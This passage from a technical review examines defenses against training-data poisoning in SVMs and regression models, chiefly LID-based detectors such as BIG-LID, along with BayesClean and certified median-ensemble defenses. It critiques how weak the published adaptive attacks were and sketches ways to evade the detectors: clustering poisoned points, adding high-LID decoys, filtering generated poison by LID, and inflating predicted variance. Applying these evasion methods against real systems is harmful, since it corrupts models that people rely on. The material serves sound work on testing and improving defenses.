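| BIG-LID | One gradient attack | Partly (limited moves) | One attack |
| D2L and FedCorr | None (random label errors only) | None | None |

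The "partly" entries are attacks that keep poisoned points close to harmless or clean ones but do not account for the poisoned points' LID.

Weerasinghe and colleagues end the K-LID-SVM preprint by suggesting that later work build K-LID into the attacks and measure how much damage an attacker must give up to avoid detection. This test would be fairly easy to run for label flips. Flipping labels doesn't move any points, so an attacker who knows the defender's settings and weight curve can estimate every point's new weight for any set of flips. An attack like alfa could then search for the flips that do the most damage to the weighted SVM. It might favour groups of neighbouring points, because flipped neighbours can make one another harder to detect.

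### BIG-LID's adaptive test

BIG-LID is the only defense in the table whose designers tried an adaptive attack. The attacker maximizes

E − a Σ LID(x),

where E is the error on the attacker's validation set, the sum runs over all the poisoned points, and a sets the cost of a high LID. The rest of the attack stays the same.

With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the adaptive attack raised mean squared error by less than 1 percent on all three data sets. The plain attack had raised it by 7 to 29 percent. Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that BIG-LID "makes adaptive attacks impractical".

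They attribute the failure to how the attacker calculates the gradient. To work out how a small move would change a point's LID, the attacker assumes that the point keeps the same k nearest neighbours. But the neighbours change as the point moves. Suppose k is 2, a poisoned point lies at 0 on a line, and clean points lie at −1, 2 and 2.2. The two nearest are at −1 and 2, which gives an estimated LID of 2.9. If the attacker moves the poisoned point to 1 and assumes the same two neighbours, the estimate is still 2.9. But the two nearest points are now at 2 and 2.2, which gives an estimate of 11.0.

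The LID estimate does not jump when one neighbour replaces another, because both are at the same distance from the point. An attacker can therefore lower LID for a while by taking short steps and updating the neighbours after each one. A greater difficulty for the attacker is that the search may settle at a nearby position where LID is low but the point does little damage.

It is also unclear what the result of less than 1 percent measures, because the paper does not state whether BIG-LID was running during the adaptive test. If it was off, the new poison was nearly harmless even to an undefended model. If it was on, the result should be compared with the plain attack against a model that BIG-LID also protects, but the figures for the plain attack come from a model with no defense.

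### Why the attack may have been weak

The two terms in the attacker's objective have very different sizes. Responses lie between 0 and 1, so a typical mean squared error might be 0.02. One hundred poisoned points with a LID of 5 have a total LID of 500. If the weight a is 1, lowering that total by 1 is worth as much to the attacker as raising the error from 0.02 to 1.02, so the search will concentrate almost entirely on lowering LID. Setting a to 0.00001 would reduce the penalty to 0.005, much closer to the error. The paper gives no value for a and no results for a range of values.

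Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had this problem with an objective that combined damage and stealth. In an example with artificial data, the attacker produced obvious outliers when stealth had no weight, but already produced ordinary-looking points at a weight of 0.4. They made the change gradual by dividing each term by a reference value.

The starting points may be another obstacle, because each poisoned point begins as a copy of a clean point that stays in the training set. Its nearest neighbour is therefore at distance zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes the estimated LID zero, its lowest possible value. The table shows how the estimate changes as the copy moves away from the original, with k = 4 and the other three neighbours kept at distances of 2, 3 and 4.

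| Distance from the original | Estimated LID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.69 |

A move of 0.001 would do almost no damage, but it raises LID a quarter as much as a move of 1 does. Unless the attack's code ignores exact copies, the penalty could keep poisoned points almost where they started. That alone could keep the rise in error below 1 percent.

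The attacker does not need such low values, because BIG-LID treats only points with high LID as suspicious. A better objective would penalize LID only when it exceeds the level common among clean points. The attacker could also start several poisoned points from the same clean point and move them together, so that they keep one another's LID low.

An attacker could also create poisoned points first and then select among them by LID. In the earlier example of BIG-LID's mixture model, the logarithm of LID had a mean of 1.0 for clean points and 1.6 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. About 16 percent of the poisoned points would fall below 1.3, where values are more typical of clean points. The attacker could create 630 poisoned points with the plain attack and submit only the 100 or so below that level. These points might do less damage than the rest, but the attacker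 would not need a gradient for LID.

The test did not target BIG-LID's other steps either. The attacker still assumes ordinary training in the inner level of the two-level problem, so it ignores the low weights that BIG-LID gives to suspects. An attacker who accounted for the whole defense could look for points that do damage but rank low on BIG-LID's measure of influence, since only the most influential points reach the LID step. The attacker could also add a few decoys with extremely high LID. One of the mixture's two curves might then fit the decoys, while the other covered both the clean points and the remaining poison. This might only delay detection, because BIG-LID would put the decoys on its suspect list and search again in the next round.

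These attacks are untested, and some may fail. But the published test covered only one form of attack, and that attack's failure does not rule out an effective poison.

### How the LID detector for altered test inputs failed

Weerasinghe and colleagues say that their result supports earlier findings, including those in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Athalye and colleagues do make the same point about changing neighbours, but they use it to explain why an earlier adaptive attack on LID was too weak, and then defeat the LID detector in another way.

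Ma and colleagues built a detector that passes an input's LID at each layer of a neural network to a logistic regression classifier. They trained the classifier on normal inputs, altered inputs and inputs with random noise, labeling the noisy ones as normal.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Starting from an image x, they looked for an altered image x′ that minimized

‖x − x′‖² + α(loss(x′) + LID penalty(x′)).

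The attack combines a term that keeps the change small, a loss term that favours a wrong answer, and a term that favours a low LID, but it never succeeded.

Athalye and colleagues regard this as a sign that the search got stuck. The formula discourages large changes but does not forbid them, so an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a genuine picture of a dog. They found that the images the search produced either failed to fool the network or still triggered the detector.

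They then removed the LID penalty. Their new attack ignored the detector and looked for images that the network would misclassify with high confidence, while changing each pixel value by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy fell to 2 percent. The detector classified 97 percent of the altered images as normal, compared with 98 percent of unmodified images. It therefore flagged 3 percent of the attacks and 2 percent of the ordinary images, which is almost no detection at all. (A summary table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 5 percent with a limit of 0.031. A looser limit should not help the network, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, but either is a severe failure.)

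The detector failed against an attacker who ignored LID, although it had withstood one who tried to lower LID. Lu and colleagues also found in 2018 that detection worsened as the attacker's confidence setting rose. Ma and colleagues had not presented LID as a complete defense and had left attacks with different confidence settings to future work.

Athalye and colleagues ask whether high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. The same question applies to poison, because BIG-LID looks for high LID while N-LID CVX works against poison whose LID appears to be low.

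Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference, including the LID detector. Seven depended on making gradients uninformative, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Their paper also lists signs that an attack is too weak to be a fair test, such as attackers with less knowledge of the system doing better than attackers with more.

BIG-LID's test may show this sign. An attacker who knows about BIG-LID can always use the plain attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. BIG-LID kept the effect of the plain attack below 5 percent on House and Appliances at poisoning rates up to 6 percent. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the plain attack could well have raised the defended model's error by more than 1 percent, which would make the adaptive attack weaker.

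Athalye and colleagues suggest running several attacks and counting only the most successful one for each input. An equivalent test of BIG-LID would run several poisoning attacks, including the plain one, and report the highest error on each data set.

### What carries over to training data

The warning about failed searches applies to BIG-LID, because its adaptive test used a similar LID penalty and, according to its designers, failed for the same reason. The high-confidence attack is harder to adapt to poisoning. It needs a trained network that the attacker can query or copy, and it succeeds once that network misclassifies one image. A poisoner has to change what a model learns after the defense has reduced the weight of suspicious points, which is harder and takes more computation.

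But a poisoner can lower a point's LID by adding other points beside it, because the SVM and regression defenses take neighbours from the training data, part of which comes from the attacker. A test-time attacker can't do this against Ma and colleagues' detector, which compares each input with a batch of clean examples that the attacker has no control over.

The K-LID-SVM preprint describes a similar difference in a 2017 study of outlier filters by Jacob Steinhardt and others. A filter trained on clean data worked well, but an attacker could subvert a filter trained on poisoned data.

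### Attacks that get past data filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poison specifically to pass filters that delete unusual training points. They tested five filters, each with a different measure of what makes a point suspicious:

- its distance from the centre of its class
- its position along the line that joins the two class centres
- its loss under the trained model
- how poorly it fits the main directions of variation in the data
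- its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour

Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them. Koh and colleagues instead searched only for poisoned points that should pass the filters, and they placed these points close together so that none would look isolated.

They also avoided solving the full two-level problem. In one of their three attacks, the attacker first chooses a faulty model, then looks for poisoned points that would make training produce it. This way, the attacker does not have to calculate how each small change to a poisoned point would affect the trained model.

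Adding 3 percent poison raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 percent, and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 percent. The neighbour-based filter gave almost no extra protection. This is expected with clustered poison, because a point with five other poisoned points beside it is very close to its fifth neighbour. The attacks did little harm on MNIST images of ones and sevens, so the damage also depends on the data.

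None of the five filters uses LID, but LID is even more sensitive to close neighbours than they are. Searching for neighbours in random batches would not solve the problem. With 3 percent poison, about 95 percent of batches of 100 contain at least one poisoned point, and a single very close neighbour is enough to keep LID low.

BIG-LID would treat poisoned points with a low LID as clean. In K-LID-SVM, clustering could lower the cross-class ratio of poisoned points that share a label. N-LID CVX would be more likely to detect a small cluster, but it could miss one with more than k points.

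These predictions follow from the formulas, and experiments might reveal other obstacles for the attacker. For example, sample weights can limit the damage even when the defender misjudges some of the poisoned points. But a defense that relies on poisoned points being isolated offers little protection against an attacker who places them together.

### Stealthy poison in regression

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published their stealthy attack on regression in January 2026. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defense, and maximizes

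α × damage − (1 − α) × R,

where damage is the error on validation data, R measures the risk of detection, and both have been rescaled. With α at 1, the attacker cares only about damage. With α at 0.1, stealth matters far more.

The risk R depends on how far the poison lies from the regression line that clean data would give. Let σ be the typical size of an error around this line. The attacker measures the poison's mean squared distance from the line after raising it by σ, does the same after lowering it by σ, and multiplies the results. For a single poisoned point at height e above or below the clean line, R is proportional to

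(e² − σ²)².

A point σ from the line has zero risk by this measure, while points at 2σ and 3σ score 9σ⁴ and 64σ⁴. The attacker therefore prefers errors of a normal size, which are large enough to shift the line but too small to stand out. For a batch of points, R is zero only when all of them lie σ from the line on the same side, where their small effects add up instead of cancelling.

The experiments used data on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with training sets of 253 to 9,868 points. The poisoning rate ranged from 0 to 45 percent, a much higher maximum than in the LID experiments on regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that high rates are realistic when the data comes from many sensors of the same type, because one weakness can give an attacker control of them all.

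The first tests covered TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER on linear models. When α was 0.1, most of these defenses increased the model's error. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defenses helped only at poisoning rates below about 15 percent and increased the error at higher rates. Tests on small neural networks with two of the data sets gave similar results.

In an artificial example, TRIM began to delete clean points and keep poisoned ones when the poisoning rate exceeded about 24 percent, even though it was given the correct number of poisoned points.

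The defenses' settings may explain part of the poor results. Some defenses need a preset deletion rate, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fixed at 40 percent of the data, whatever the actual poisoning rate. With 10 percent poison, such a defense deletes at least three clean points for every poisoned one. Stealthier poison also did less damage to undefended models, so there was less to gain from removing it. However, Huber regression, which does not delete points, still performed poorly on every data set except Appliances.

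Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test BIG-LID, although they discuss it and prepared the heart disease and appliance data the same way its designers did. The BIG-LID paper proves no limit on the damage that poison can do, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues list BIG-LID among methods with provable guarantees of robustness. SEVER does have such a guarantee.

It is hard to predict how BIG-LID would perform against this attack. The risk R depends only on a point's distance from the regression line, not on its distance from other points. A poisoned point could therefore have a normal residual but an unusual combination of features, and BIG-LID might detect its high LID. But at a poisoning rate of 45 percent, many poisoned points would have poisoned neighbours, which could lower their LID.

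### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defense called BayesClean. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The defender fits this model to all the data, removes points that lie too far from their predicted values, and trains the final model on the rest.

The limit depends on the predicted standard deviation, which grows when poison makes the data noisier. The defender therefore does not need to know the poisoning rate or have a trusted data set.

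In the experiments, BayesClean rejected points more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If errors are normally distributed and the rule applies equally above and below the prediction, it keeps only about 38 percent of clean points. (The printed formula compares absolute values, so it may keep more points on one side than the other.) Such a strict rule could do harm on data where every point matters.

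BayesClean performed about as well as the other defenses when the poisoning rate was low and the attacker ignored stealth. It did better than most of them at poisoning rates above 20 to 30 percent, even against stealthy attacks. DUTI, helped by its trusted data, also did well except on the Boston house prices dataset.

These tests do not cover an attacker who knows about BayesClean. Such an attacker might add some conspicuous poison to increase the predicted standard deviation, so that the defender accepts more of the remaining poison.

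### Defenses with guarantees

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result by more than a stated amount. The proof also covers adaptive attackers, so it does not depend on whether researchers have found the best attack. Hammoudeh (2023) developed certified defenses for regression in a doctoral dissertation on poisoning and related attacks.

One standard method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the median of their predictions. Suppose a defender divides 10,100 house sales into 101 parts, and 71 of the resulting models predict that a house will sell for less than $300,000. The median stays below that price as long as at least 51 models predict less, so an attacker has to raise at least 21 of the 71 predictions to $300,000 or above. This takes at least 21 poisoned points if each added point goes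 into only one part and does not affect how the other points are divided.

The guarantee covers only 20 poisoned points, about 0.2 percent of the training set, whereas the LID experiments on regression went up to 10 or 20 percent. For higher poisoning rates, the defender still has to rely on experiments. Each model also learns from only 100 sales, which may reduce its accuracy.

A defender could combine the two approaches by training all 101 models with N-LID CVX, because the guarantee does not depend on how each model learns from its own part of the data. The LID estimates would be rough with only 100 points in each part, but errors in them could not weaken the guarantee for a given set of predictions. BIG-LID would need more care because it also uses a validation set. If the models shared a validation set that the attacker could poison, a single bad point could affect all of them.
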